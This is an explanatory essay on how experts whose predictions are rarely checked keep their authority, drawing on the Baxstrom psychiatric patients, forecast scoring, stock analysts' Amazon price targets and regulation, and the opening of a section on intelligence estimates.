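# How fields keep authority for judgments whose outcomes are never observed

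## What it means for a judgment never to be checked

Most experts find out sooner or later whether they were right. A weather forecaster knows by tomorrow night whether tomorrow's forecast was correct. Learning whether a judgment was correct is usually called outcome feedback. Some experts rarely or never get it, yet courts, governments and investors rely on them. Stock analysts, intelligence agencies, economic forecasters, nuclear risk assessors, fingerprint examiners and people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe all face some version of this problem.

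Suppose a psychiatrist tells a court that a patient will attack someone if released, and the court keeps the patient in a secure hospital. The public stays safe whether or not the psychiatrist was right. The patient could disprove the prediction only by living peacefully outside, which the detention prevents. Good behaviour on the ward doesn't disprove it, because the staff can credit the locked doors. In *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, a review of the research up to the mid-1970s, Monahan put this lack of feedback first among the reasons clinicians predict far more violence than occurs.

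### The Baxstrom patients

A 1966 court ruling made the missing outcomes observable for nearly a thousand such patients. Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a short sentence for assault in New York when a prison physician certified him insane. The state moved him to Dannemora, a hospital run by the prison department, and kept him there after his sentence ended in December 1961 because the state's Department of Mental Hygiene had decided without a hearing that he was unsuitable for a civil hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied him the equal protection of the laws. Other people facing commitment could ask a jury to review their sanity, and the state had to show a judge that they were dangerous before sending them to a place like Dannemora, but Baxstrom got neither safeguard. The Court did not consider whether predictions of dangerousness were accurate.

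New York then transferred everyone in his position from two hospitals for the criminally insane to 18 civil ones. The follow-up studies give the total as 967 patients, though an early report, *Operation Baxstrom After One Year*, gives 969. The civil hospitals set up secure wards and taught their staff judo, but these precautions proved largely unnecessary. Henry Steadman, in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973), reported that only 26 of the 967, or 2.7 percent, had returned to a hospital for the criminally insane by 1970. One patient in five had any assault on record over the four years, in hospital or outside. In his sample, 121 patients reached the community and spent an average of about two and a half years there. The police arrested 21 of them, and the courts convicted nine. Monahan counts one conviction for a violent act among them.

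These numbers should be read with care, because no psychiatrist had written down a probability for each patient; the prediction was implicit in the refusal to transfer them. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in such institutions, and Steadman warned against applying the result to the younger people then entering the system. Official records also miss some violence. Victims in eight American cities reported only 40 to 50 percent of violent crime, and the police sometimes took a violent person to hospital instead of making an arrest. Still, the psychiatrists' sorting had some value. Steadman compared the group with 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two preceding years, and only 6 percent of the approved patients had an assault on record, against 20 percent of those refused. But the approved men were ten years older on average,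 which may explain much of the gap.

Even allowing for all that, four out of five patients had no recorded assault. After a similar ruling freed 438 patients in Pennsylvania, 14 percent injured someone over the next four years. Across the eight studies in Monahan's review, between 54 and 99 percent of the people clinicians or formulas had classified as dangerous had no recorded dangerous act afterwards.

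The transfers worked as a test because no clinician chose who would go. In ordinary release records, someone did choose, which creates a problem that researchers who build statistical risk tools now call "selective labels". *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that when a judge refuses bail, nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. A model trained on released defendants therefore learns how people behave when a judge already thought them safe enough to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem wherever an earlier decision screened people in or out.

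The results did little to reduce psychiatrists' role in court. In September 1971 a new New York law began requiring two psychiatrists to report whether defendants unfit for trial were dangerous. Steadman found that judges followed psychiatrists' recommendations about 90 percent of the time. The profession eventually denied that it could reliably predict dangerousness. In a 1982 court brief quoted in Prison Legal News' *Psychiatry Can't Predict Violent Behavior*, the American Psychiatric Association put the error rate of long-term predictions at two in three or worse, even under the best conditions.

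### Five ways an outcome goes missing

Detention hides an outcome by preventing it. Outcomes also disappear for other reasons:

1. Nobody can observe the quantity. An economist may estimate how much a country could produce without pushing up inflation, but no statistical office ever measures that figure directly.
2. The outcome depends on a road not taken. The detained patient belongs here. What is missing is a counterfactual: what would have happened had someone made a different choice.
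3. The claim is too vague or too secret to score. An intelligence estimate that calls an invasion "a real possibility" is compatible with invasion and with peace, and the public may not see it for decades.
4. The event is too rare. If an engineer puts the chance of a reactor accident at one in 100,000 per year, no one will live long enough to count the accidents.
5. No one could be left to score it. Had a forecaster given a 10 percent chance to human extinction from AI, and had extinction followed, there would be nobody to award the point.

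A judgment can be uncheckable for several reasons at once. New York's 1971 law defined a dangerous defendant, in effect, as one whose presence is dangerous to other people's safety. Steadman rightly called this definition tautological. How violence is defined also greatly affects how accurate predictions appear. In one study that Monahan describes, 16 percent of the people predicted to be violent turned out to be violent when the researchers counted only killings, assaults and rapes. The figure rose to 53 percent when they added robbery, all sex offences, weapons offences and disturbing the peace. A committee can quickly fix a vague definition, but finding out what detained people would have done if free requires releasing some whom the experts would rather keep.

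### What a score would measure

When outcomes are observed, three measures separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose a psychiatrist assesses ten patients before a hospital releases them, and gives five of them an 80 percent chance of committing an assault and the other five a 20 percent chance. Four of the first five and one of the second five then assault someone.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. This psychiatrist is perfectly calibrated, because 80 percent of the patients given an 80 percent chance of violence were violent, as were 20 percent of those given a 20 percent chance. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and the psychiatrist is good at this too.

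The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared gap between each forecast's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and lower is better. Eight of the ten forecasts leaned the right way, each with a gap of 0.2 and a squared gap of 0.04. The other two leaned the wrong way, each with a gap of 0.8 and a squared gap of 0.64. The squared gaps total 1.60, so the score is 0.16.

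| Forecasts for the same ten patients | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five, 20% for five | Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| 50% for everyone | Yes, since half were violent | No | 0.25 |
| 100% for five, 0% for five | No, overconfident | Yes | 0.20 |

If the hospital acts on the forecasts and keeps the first five patients locked up, the forecasts that justified the detentions can't be scored. Only the five "20 percent" forecasts remain. One of those five patients commits an assault, so the psychiatrist's record still shows perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16. The record would be the same if the high forecasts had been worthless. If only one of the five detained patients would have hurt anyone, the full score would have been 0.34, worse than forecasting 50 percent for every patient, and no one would ever know.

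Clinicians can also tell more dangerous people from less dangerous ones and still be wrong about most of those they call dangerous, so the word "accuracy" can mislead. In a ten-year study of almost 600 offenders by Kozol and colleagues, which Monahan reviews, 34.7 percent of those the clinicians called dangerous committed a serious assault within five years, against 8 percent of those they called safe. The clinicians were wrong about roughly two out of every three people they called dangerous.

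### When experience teaches and when it does not

Experts need to see outcomes to become good at judgment, as well as to prove that they are. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had both studied intuitive judgment, Kahneman documenting its errors and Klein its successes among people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

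Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them can spot an infant with a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because the early signs exist and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Predictions of dangerousness seem to fail both. There is no feedback, and the regularities are weak. When Steadman looked for background traits that separated the 26 returned patients from the rest, only age and the severity of the criminal record did, and more than 90 percent of the patients with the worst records never returned.

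Feedback can mislead even when it arrives. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. Psychiatric detention also distorts feedback. A psychiatrist will hear, probably from the newspapers, about a released patient who attacks a stranger, but never about a detained patient who would have harmed nobody, so caution will look better over time.

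An expert's confidence does not show whether a judgment is accurate. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling stayed as strong as before. Authority earned at one task also carries over to others. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill at some parts of a job and none at others. A psychotherapist may know a patient very well and get good feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous, so neither the therapist nor the client can easily tell where the skill stops.

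Using a formula helps with some of this, because algorithms apply weak cues more consistently than people do and tend to outperform them in noisy environments. But Kahneman and Klein say an algorithm requires a reliable, measurable criterion, so a formula for dangerousness needs the same outcome data that the psychiatrist lacks.

### What buyers can judge

Economists distinguish search goods such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, from experience goods such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying. Car repair is the standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screw. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and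 Computer Specialists*, sort the resulting abuses into too little treatment, too much treatment, and charging for work that was never done. They cite an estimate that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary, and a Swiss finding that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven kinds of major surgery.

Markets have found partial remedies for sellers who know the truth and might hide it. Warranties guard against too little treatment, separating doctors from pharmacies removes the profit in prescribing too much, and a customer can ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot. Unchecked experts differ from these sellers because they don't know the truth themselves. Even a perfectly honest psychiatrist in the detention case knows it no better than the judge does, and a second opinion comes from someone who has had just as little feedback.

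### Five stand-ins for validation

The direct way to establish that an expert should be believed is validation, which means testing the expert or the method against known outcomes. Fields that cannot or do not do this offer substitutes, five of which are common.

Sound method means that the expert followed the right steps, weighed the evidence and reasoned consistently. These are virtues, but Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that an astrologer's reasoning can be consistent, even eloquent, and have no link to performance.

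Agreement among peers is another substitute for checking outcomes. Researchers in Klein's tradition most often identify experts by asking their colleagues. This works tolerably for fire captains, because their colleagues can see how far the fire spread. Where results aren't visible, peer opinion may reflect little more than reputation. *Expert Status and Performance* reports that in workshops with life scientists, people's ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of it. People can agree this strongly about who the experts are whether or not they are right.

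Clients' approval comes third. For example, New York judges followed the psychiatrists in 90 percent of cases, but the judges had no better information than the psychiatrists did, so their agreement added no evidence.

Some experts offer a useful explanation instead of an accurate forecast. Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* summarises an essay in which the economist John Cochrane argues that economies are too tangled to predict in detail, so a simple picture and a few basic principles are the best guide to policy. Grawitch's *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail* likewise holds that experts are there to make sense of present problems and that prediction is the wrong test of them. This view has some merit, since a doctor who explains an illness well has helped even if she cannot say when it will end. But an explanation that guides action implies a forecast of what the action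 will do, and that forecast can be wrong.

The last stand-in for checking a judgment is official position. Baxstrom stayed in Dannemora because the law gave the decision to the Department of Mental Hygiene, and no court could review its determinations in such cases.

Any of the five may go along with accuracy, and in some fields they surely do. But checking this in a particular field requires known outcomes, which the field lacks.

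### Whether clients want accuracy at all

All of this assumes that people who consult experts want the truth and cannot get it. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that they want it. In an essay for Cato Unbound, he describes trying to sell companies on internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on sales figures and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate than their existing forecasts, but usually did not want them. He adds that television stations do not generally choose weather presenters for their accuracy.

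Hanson argues that nobody scores forecasts because few customers want this done, since they value forecasts for other reasons. Readers enjoy associating themselves with an impressive pundit. Universities reward mastery of difficult tools more than correct predictions. A manager needs a coalition behind a project, and an honest estimate that it will finish late can break the coalition or, if the project fails, prove that somebody knew about the problem beforehand.

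His evidence is mostly his own sales experience and what acquaintances told him, and he concedes that thinking carefully about the future may instead take more effort than people admit. Still, his explanation fits the detention case rather well. Monahan notes that releasing a patient who then attacks someone brings bad publicity, while detaining a harmless one has almost no consequences for the predictor, and Steadman thought that the public and the legislators wanted the caution they got. A court in that position may be seeking protection from blame.

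The two accounts predict different things where outcomes are easy to see. If missing feedback were the only problem, experts with visible results would be scored regularly, and Hanson's example of weather presenters suggests that they often are not. His remedy is to legalise betting on disputed forecasts and to make it shameful to refuse a bet. That could work for a sales target or an election, but a bet on what a detained patient would have done if released could never be settled.

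## Stock analysts: Amazon at $400 and at $50

Share prices are public and change by the second, so stock analysts ought to be among the easiest experts to check. Most of the analysts quoted in the news work on the "sell side", for banks and brokers that sell shares and handle trades. Each writes reports on a group of companies. A report usually includes a recommendation to buy, hold or sell and a price target, the price the analyst expects the share to reach, normally within 12 months. The main readers are professional investors such as pension funds and fund managers, who have mostly paid for research through commissions on trades they send to the analyst's firm. The firm may also earn fees from the companies its analysts write about, for example by selling their new shares, so it has a reason to want positive reports.

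After 12 months anyone can compare a price target with the actual share price. But the target depends on a judgment of what the share is worth, which nobody can observe. In theory a share is worth all the profits the company will ever earn for its holder, with later profits counting for less because people prefer money now and want a reward for risk. The accuracy of a target therefore doesn't establish whether the valuation behind it was good.

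### How Blodget reached $400

On 16 December 1998 Henry Blodget, a little-known analyst at the bank CIBC Oppenheimer, raised his price target for Amazon's stock from $150 to $400. Amazon sold books, music and videos online and had never made a profit. Its stock had closed at $242.75 the day before. CNNfn's *Amazon soars on $400 target* (1998) reported that the stock rose more than 19 percent that day, and quoted Blodget's warnings that it was "scary to buy" and its valuation "clearly more art than science".

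Jonathan Cohen of Merrill Lynch replied that Amazon was worth $50. Beunza and Garud (2005), who closely read both men's reports in *Securities Analysts as Frame-Makers*, date the reply to the same day and call it a "sell". CBS News, which reported the $50 figure on the Thursday in *The Amazon.com Debate, Round II*, gives a milder rating of "reduce" for the medium term and "neutral" for the long term. One analyst's number was eight times the other's, though both had seen the same news about Amazon's sales after Thanksgiving.

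Blodget explained his arithmetic. He averaged three figures:

1. Amazon's share was trading at 15 times the next year's expected sales. He applied that multiple to his official forecast of sales in 2000, $1.5 billion, and got $380 a share.
2. He applied a multiple of 10 to a more aggressive forecast for 2000, $3 billion, and got $500.
3. He took the profit that Amazon might make in five years if it grew aggressively, $10 a share, discounted it at 20 percent a year, and got $300.

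The average is $393, which he rounded up to $400. The $380 estimate is based on the assumption that investors a year later would pay as many dollars for each dollar of expected sales as they were paying in December 1998. If they were already paying too much, the target included the same mistake. It therefore could not show whether $242.75 was a sensible price.

Blodget's explanation leaves out the multiple of profit needed to reach $300. Discounting $10 over five years at 20 percent means dividing it by 1.2 five times, which gives about $4, and $300 is about 75 times that. So Blodget was in effect assuming that investors in 2003 would pay 75 times a year's profit for the share. (If he discounted over only four years, because the target was for a year ahead, the multiple is about 62.) At a multiple of 20, which is more usual for a company whose growth has settled down, the same $10 of profit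 supports a price of $80.

### Dell or Barnes & Noble

Neither man could know Amazon's sales or profits years ahead, so each based his estimates on a company he thought similar. Beunza and Garud call the result a "calculative frame", made up of a category for the company, an analogy with another company and a figure to watch that fit together. Blodget put Amazon in a new category, the Internet company, compared it with Dell, which sold computers directly to customers, and watched Amazon's sales growth. Cohen classed Amazon as a bookseller, compared it with Barnes & Noble, a profitable chain with more than 1,000 shops, and watched Amazon's losses.

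Blodget listed four views of Amazon's future: it would never make money, or its net profit would be 1 or 2 percent of sales like other retailers, 8 percent like Dell, or 15 percent like a cross between Dell and Yahoo. He chose the Dell comparison. His figures imply about 60 million shares, so a profit of $10 a share on the $10 billion of sales he thought possible within five years is a net margin of 6 percent. With a retailer's margin of 1 to 2 percent and everything else unchanged, his $300 a share becomes $50 to $100, much closer to Cohen's $50.

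Cohen assumed an operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) of 10 percent, not far below Blodget's 12. They disagreed more about sales. In their reports that autumn, Cohen forecast sales of $0.8 billion in 2000, because bookselling is a limited market, and Blodget forecast $2.5 billion, because he saw no reason for Amazon to stop at books, music and videos. Beunza and Garud attribute the whole gap between $400 and $50 to these estimates. But sales three times as high and margins a fifth higher would make profits not quite four times as high, and $400 is eight times $50. The rest of the gap must come from how much each man thought investors should pay for a dollar of Amazon's profit, which also depends on whether Amazon looks like a young technology company or a bookshop.

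The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same news. In April 1999 Amazon said that its losses for the year would be larger than expected. Abelson, a journalist at *Barron's*, took this as proof that the business didn't work. Blodget answered that there was "a big difference between 'losing' money and 'investing' money", and that Amazon would be worth less if it cut its spending to show a profit early. He might have been right, but his argument meant that no loss in 1999 could count against him. His view was still testable because he had written in 1998 that Amazon would start reporting profits in the spring of 2001.

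### Which outcome decides who was right

Blodget's sales forecasts for 2000 were closer than Cohen's. According to Amazon's annual report, the company sold $2.76 billion of goods that year, more than three times Cohen's forecast. Blodget's official December figure of $1.5 billion was also too low, while his aggressive one was about 9 percent too high. His forecast of $10 billion by 2003 was much less accurate. Sales grew only 13 percent in 2001, to $3.12 billion, and would have had to more than triple in the next two years to reach that figure.

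Which analyst the share price supports depends on the day. Amazon later split its shares, turning one share from December 1998 into six, so the table converts every price back to 1998 terms. The table draws on *Amazon Breaks $1,600* (Elfenbein, 2013), a January 2006 New York Times article, and *Wall Street Increases Amazon Targets as Shares Pop After Results* (Meyer, 2018).

| Date | Price in 1998 terms | Nearer to |
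|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | above $400 | Blodget |
| Shortly after 11 September 2001 | about $36 | Cohen |
| January 2006 | about $288 | Blodget |
| January 2013 | about $1,600 | Blodget |
| February 2018 | about $8,340 | Blodget |

Someone who bought Amazon at $289, the closing price on the day of Blodget's report, had made no profit seven years later, but by holding until 2018 would have had almost thirty times the original money.

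Amazon passed Blodget's 12-month target in three weeks, so by the ordinary test he was right, but his report helped raise the price. The Irish Times' *Wall Street analysts repeat history with Amazon.com* attributes the speed of the climb to the media attention. A forecaster who influences the outcome gets credit he hasn't earned, like the physician who predicted typhoid accurately because his unwashed hands spread it.

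The long rise to 2018 does not show what the share was worth in 1998, though it seems to vindicate Blodget more fully. Amazon paid no dividends, so a holder's whole return came from the share price. Discounting the 2018 price back to December 1998 at Blodget's own 20 percent a year gives about $255, roughly the market price before his report. At 10 percent a year it gives about $1,350. The right rate depends on how likely Amazon was to fail, which cannot be determined from its survival alone. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could well run out of money within a year. It did not, but nobody can say how close it came or how likely shareholders were to lose everything.

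Suria's case also shows how loosely reward follows accuracy. Amazon's share price fell, six analysts downgraded the company on a single day that July after it missed Blodget's sales forecast, and Suria became a star, although the default he had warned of never happened. Blodget was right about sales and wrong about the price in the same note. InternetNews' *Bullish Amazon Comments Carry Net Sector Higher* reports that early in 2000 he forecast sales of $2.75 billion for that year, which was almost exact, and set a target of $100 a share ($600 in 1998 terms) for 12 to 18 months ahead. The shares had fallen by more than 80 percent in a year by the time Amazon's founder wrote *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001).

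### How often price targets come true

One famous call is little evidence about a whole profession. The main evidence on American analysts as a group comes from *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013), which examined 492,647 12-month targets from 2000 to 2009. At the end of the 12 months, 38 percent of the targets were met, and 64 percent were met at some time during the period. The average absolute error was 45 percent, the same as if an analyst had given a $100 share a target of $120 and it ended the year at $75. The targets were also too optimistic, implying returns that exceeded the actual returns by 15 percent on average.

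A rough benchmark for luck gives no reason to read skill into the 64 percent. If a price wanders at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, its chance of touching a given higher level at some point in the year is about twice its chance of being above that level at the end. Doubling the 38 percent gives 76 percent, which is more than the 64 percent observed. The benchmark is only rough because real prices tend to rise over time, which narrows the ratio.

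Bradshaw and colleagues found that some analysts were consistently better than others. The differences were statistically significant but too small to matter much economically. Share prices did not respond more strongly when an analyst with a good recent record changed a target. The researchers take this to mean that investors already know how limited the skill is, but investors may instead not look at the record at all.

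*Target Price Accuracy*, by Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker, is more favourable to analysts. In 16 countries from 2002 to 2009, they found almost the same average error, 44.7 percent, and 59 percent of targets were met at some time. But in 74.5 percent of cases the analysts did at least as well as a forecast that simply repeated last year's return, and their average error was 9.8 percent smaller. This isn't a hard test, though the targets also beat forecasts based on industry price-earnings ratios or the market's recent return. Analysts with better records went on to set more accurate targets, as did those who followed more companies or concentrated on fewer countries.

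An earlier American study, covering 1997 to 2002, had found no lasting skill. Bilinski and colleagues suggest that the rules that followed the dot-com crash made analysts try harder, and that the crash itself, which dominated the earlier sample, hid any skill analysts had. They also report the earlier study's explanation that analysts have no reason to work at accurate targets because accuracy doesn't affect their pay or careers.

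Another defect of a price target as a forecast is that it is a single number with no probability attached, so nobody can check whether the analyst is calibrated or calculate a Brier score. Some analysts add a bull case and a bear case, which are valuations under good and bad conditions, and sometimes give each a probability. These cases could serve as an excuse, because an analyst who misses the target can still point out that the price fell inside the range. Hashim and Strong tested this in *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?*, using American reports from 2008 and 2009. They matched reports with and without such cases and allowed for differences between analysts and companies. They estimate that the error would have been 23.7 percent higher without the bull and bear cases. Making analysts think through how they could be wrong seems to help, at least in those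 two very turbulent years.

Buy and sell recommendations carry some information, and Beunza and Garud list several studies that support this. One found that a sample of analysts' recommendations earned mild excess returns in the month after publication. Another found that an investor who bought the highest-rated shares and bet against the lowest-rated would have beaten the market. A third found that prices moved significantly when a recommendation came out. This is weaker evidence, because a price will move if investors expect other investors to react, whether or not the analyst knows anything. The 19 percent jump after Blodget's forecast is hard to interpret for the same reason.

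Agreement among analysts doesn't add much evidence either. If a firm judges analysts against each other, copying the majority is safer than publishing a different view and risking being the only one who is wrong. Hong, Kubik and Solomon, whose work Beunza and Garud cite, found that analysts who made relatively bold earnings forecasts were more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to be promoted. Phillips and Zuckerman found the most conformity among analysts with middling reputations. Several similar price targets may therefore reflect one opinion. But Blodget and Cohen did not copy anyone, and boldness made Blodget's career. Merrill Lynch, the bank whose analyst had said $50, hired him on a seven-figure salary.

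### What clients reward

Since 1972 the magazine *Institutional Investor* has asked professional investors to vote for the best analysts, and a place on its All-America Research Team has been one of the main factors in an analyst's pay. The magazine also asked voters what they valued. In 2003, Beunza and Garud report, written reports and industry knowledge ranked highest of eight criteria, while investment recommendations and earnings estimates ranked sixth and seventh. In 2001, stock selection ranked fifth and earnings estimates sixth, behind criteria such as arranging company visits.

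The 2001 breakdown by investor size suggests one reason. Institutions managing $75 billion or more ranked stock selection sixth, while those managing $1 billion to $5 billion ranked it second. Large funds probably employ their own people to choose shares and want outside analysts to supply information, while small funds need more help with the choice itself.

The votes didn't match stock-picking results very closely. A study by the data firm Investars compared the rankings with results from 2000 to 2002 and found that only one of the 51 highest-ranked analysts was also the top stock picker. In 2000 and 2001, between 38 and 45 percent of the highest-ranked analysts did worse than their sector's average, which is not much better than chance.

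Blodget rose from third place among Internet analysts in 1999 to first in 2000. In 2001, after the crash, voters still ranked him third. Cohen, a runner-up in 1998, does not appear on any of the next three lists.

The vote continues under the name Extel. Its October 2025 results came from about 4,400 people at 1,705 investment firms, according to *A Resilient Year in America Equities Research* (DeLuca, 2025). Voters rate research firms and individual analysts, and Extel weights each vote by how much the voter's firm spends on commissions for trading American shares (Bank of America, 2026). Extel used the same kind of weighting for its European results in June 2026, which had more than 5,900 voters. The ranking measures how satisfied the best-paying customers are and doesn't compare forecasts with what happened.

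Banks openly campaign for these votes. Wells Fargo's *2026 Extel All-America Research Survey* (2026) asked clients for a "five-star vote" in about 50 sectors when the American poll opened that May. The research heads DeLuca interviewed talk about readers and relationships. Morgan Stanley's research head pointed to an almost 80 percent rise in readership and described a star analyst as "insightful, efficient, and collaborative". Her description leaves out accuracy, though she may well think it too obvious to mention.

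### The analysts' reply

Analysts have long defended their research as useful apart from its recommendations. In 1933 the economist Alfred Cowles published evidence that stock-market forecasters could not predict the market. An analyst named Robert Rhea replied that research reports were educational and weren't meant as investment advice. In 2001 another top-ranked analyst wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that clients don't care whether he says buy, hold or sell: "They just want to know why." A decade earlier, an analyst at Brown Brothers Harriman had said that institutions make their own decisions and want a well-argued case from both an optimist and a pessimist.

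In *Stories of Capitalism*, the anthropologist Leins (2018) reached a related conclusion after two years of fieldwork in a large Swiss bank, much of it among the financial analysts. When he asked them how they arrived at their forecasts, they were evasive. According to *Inventing the Future*, Ryser's interview with him, they spoke of instinct and of having to "develop a feel for the market". Leins argues that analysts put together coherent stories about possible economic futures and present them as expert research. These stories make the market seem understandable and worth investing in. In his view, the bank needs analysts because the future is unpredictable, and people won't invest in a future they cannot picture at all.

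The analysts' account and Leins's differ on who benefits. If clients want the reasoning and use it critically, the analysis is useful to them, as Blodget's idea that Amazon would sell far more than books was, whatever he thought the share was worth. If the story mainly reassures clients that investing is reasonable, the bank gains even when the story is wrong, because reassured clients trade more. Observing one bank for a couple of years can't show how common this is. The analysts' evasiveness also doesn't prove that they had no method, since skilled people often struggle to explain what they do.

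Beunza and Garud mostly side with the analysts. They think that investors gain from having several competing frames to choose from, and that punishing inaccurate analysts would push everyone towards the prevailing frame. The herding research supports that worry. But the reasons in a report also imply predictions, and many of these can be checked sooner than a share's worth can. Blodget's frame implied strong sales in 2000 and profits by spring 2001. Amazon delivered the sales, and it reported a pro forma profit, which leaves out some costs, of $35 million for the last quarter of 2001. The profit came two or three quarters late, but it was a far better result for him than the share price at the time. Someone could score analysts on such claims, which the Extel vote doesn't do, without forcing them to agree about the price.

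### The conflicts of interest and the rules that followed

The scandal that ended Blodget's career as an analyst was about honesty. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, obtained emails in which Blodget disparaged companies that he was publicly recommending. The emails that Beunza and Garud describe date from November 2000 and later and concern other Internet companies, so they don't show that he doubted his $400 target for Amazon. He left Merrill Lynch in November 2001, and in 2003 he accepted a permanent ban from the securities industry to settle fraud charges, according to Benzinga.

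That year the authorities also reached the Global Research Analyst Settlement with the banks, which eventually covered twelve of them. In *Time to Move On*, Cook, the head of FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, writes that the banks had published biased research "to curry favor with investment banking clients". The banks paid penalties and had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. They also had to pay for independent research to offer to clients, as Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) describes.

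The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added a rule for all analysts, Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC). According to an SEC commissioner's statement on the site Mondo Visione, it requires them to certify that their reports state their true views and to disclose whether anyone paid them for the particular recommendation. An analyst who sincerely believes in worthless price targets can still truthfully certify them.

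The current American rule, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, adopted in 2015, comes closer to testing results. Bankers may not review draft reports, supervise analysts or influence their pay. A price target must have a "reasonable basis", with an explanation of the method and the risks, but Blodget's three averages and Cohen's comparison with a bookshop would probably both pass. Two other clauses concern outcomes. Once a firm has rated a share for a year, its reports on that share must include a price chart marked with the firm's past ratings and targets. The committee that sets an analyst's pay must also consider how the recommended shares performed, alongside the analyst's productivity, the quality of the research and the ratings from clients.

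The chart shows a reader how forecasts turned out for one share at a time. It doesn't give an analyst's average error or compare it with that of a naive forecast, and the rule doesn't require analysts to reach any particular level of accuracy. The pay clause lets the committee give performance as little weight as it likes.

The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that on 5 December 2025 the agency consented to end the banks' remaining 2003 obligations, on the ground that Rule 2241 had replaced them. A federal court approved the change. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in *The Wall Street Journal* that it dropped the requirement for a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers talk. Cook replied that analysts at banks under the settlement had improperly sought business in a 2014 share offering anyway, and that FINRA had punished them under its own rules, which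 also cover more than 250 other firms.

The argument was almost entirely about independence. The lawyer Steven Lofchie wants to go further. In *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, he says that the rules discourage firms from producing research, and that regulators should cut back or abolish the ones on analysts' pay. Abolishing them would remove the one clause that requires a firm to consider how its analysts' recommendations turned out before setting their pay.

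## Intelligence estimates: graded for method, not accuracy

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment by government analysts about what a foreign country or group is doing or will do next. Few people can check whether one turned out to be right. The most formal American kind, the National Intelligence Estimate, gives the combined view of US intelligence agencies, and presidents and their advisers may use it in deciding whether to go to war. The agencies grade a sample of their analysts' work every year, but the grades don't take into account whether the judgments were right.

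### Why analysts rarely learn the outcome

Secrecy makes it hard to compare intelligence estimates with the facts. Foreign governments conceal their plans and weapons, so analysts may never find out whether they described them correctly. The analysts' own government then classifies the estimates, often for decades, so outsiders can't check them either. Gregory Treverton, who once chaired the council that writes the national estimates, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that somebody knows, such as the number of missiles a country owns. A mystery may have no answer yet, because it depends on what a leader will decide next year.

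Many estimates also have no end date. In March 1950 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to risk a major war before 1952. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, points out that the rest of the assessment was so open-ended that it could have applied to the whole Cold War.

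A warning can prevent the event it predicts. In 2018 Martin Herem, the new commander of Estonia's armed forces, reportedly told his chief of intelligence that the job guaranteed failure. People would blame the intelligence staff for a false alarm if they warned of war and the army's mobilisation deterred the enemy, and for failing to warn if they stayed quiet and war came.

Vague wording does as much damage as any of these. Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who led the review, later said he had meant odds of about three to one against, but President Kennedy's civilian advisers seem to have taken the phrase as encouragement. In April some 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them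 within three days.

Even that defeat doesn't settle whether "fair chance" was a good forecast. Failure is more likely for a plan with a 30 percent chance of success, but it is also common for one with a 60 percent chance. The planners had also moved the landing away from the site the Joint Chiefs had reviewed. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on such language: "Fuzzy thinking can never be proven wrong."

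### Sherman Kent's odds table

The CIA had met the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of its drafters, Sherman Kent, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

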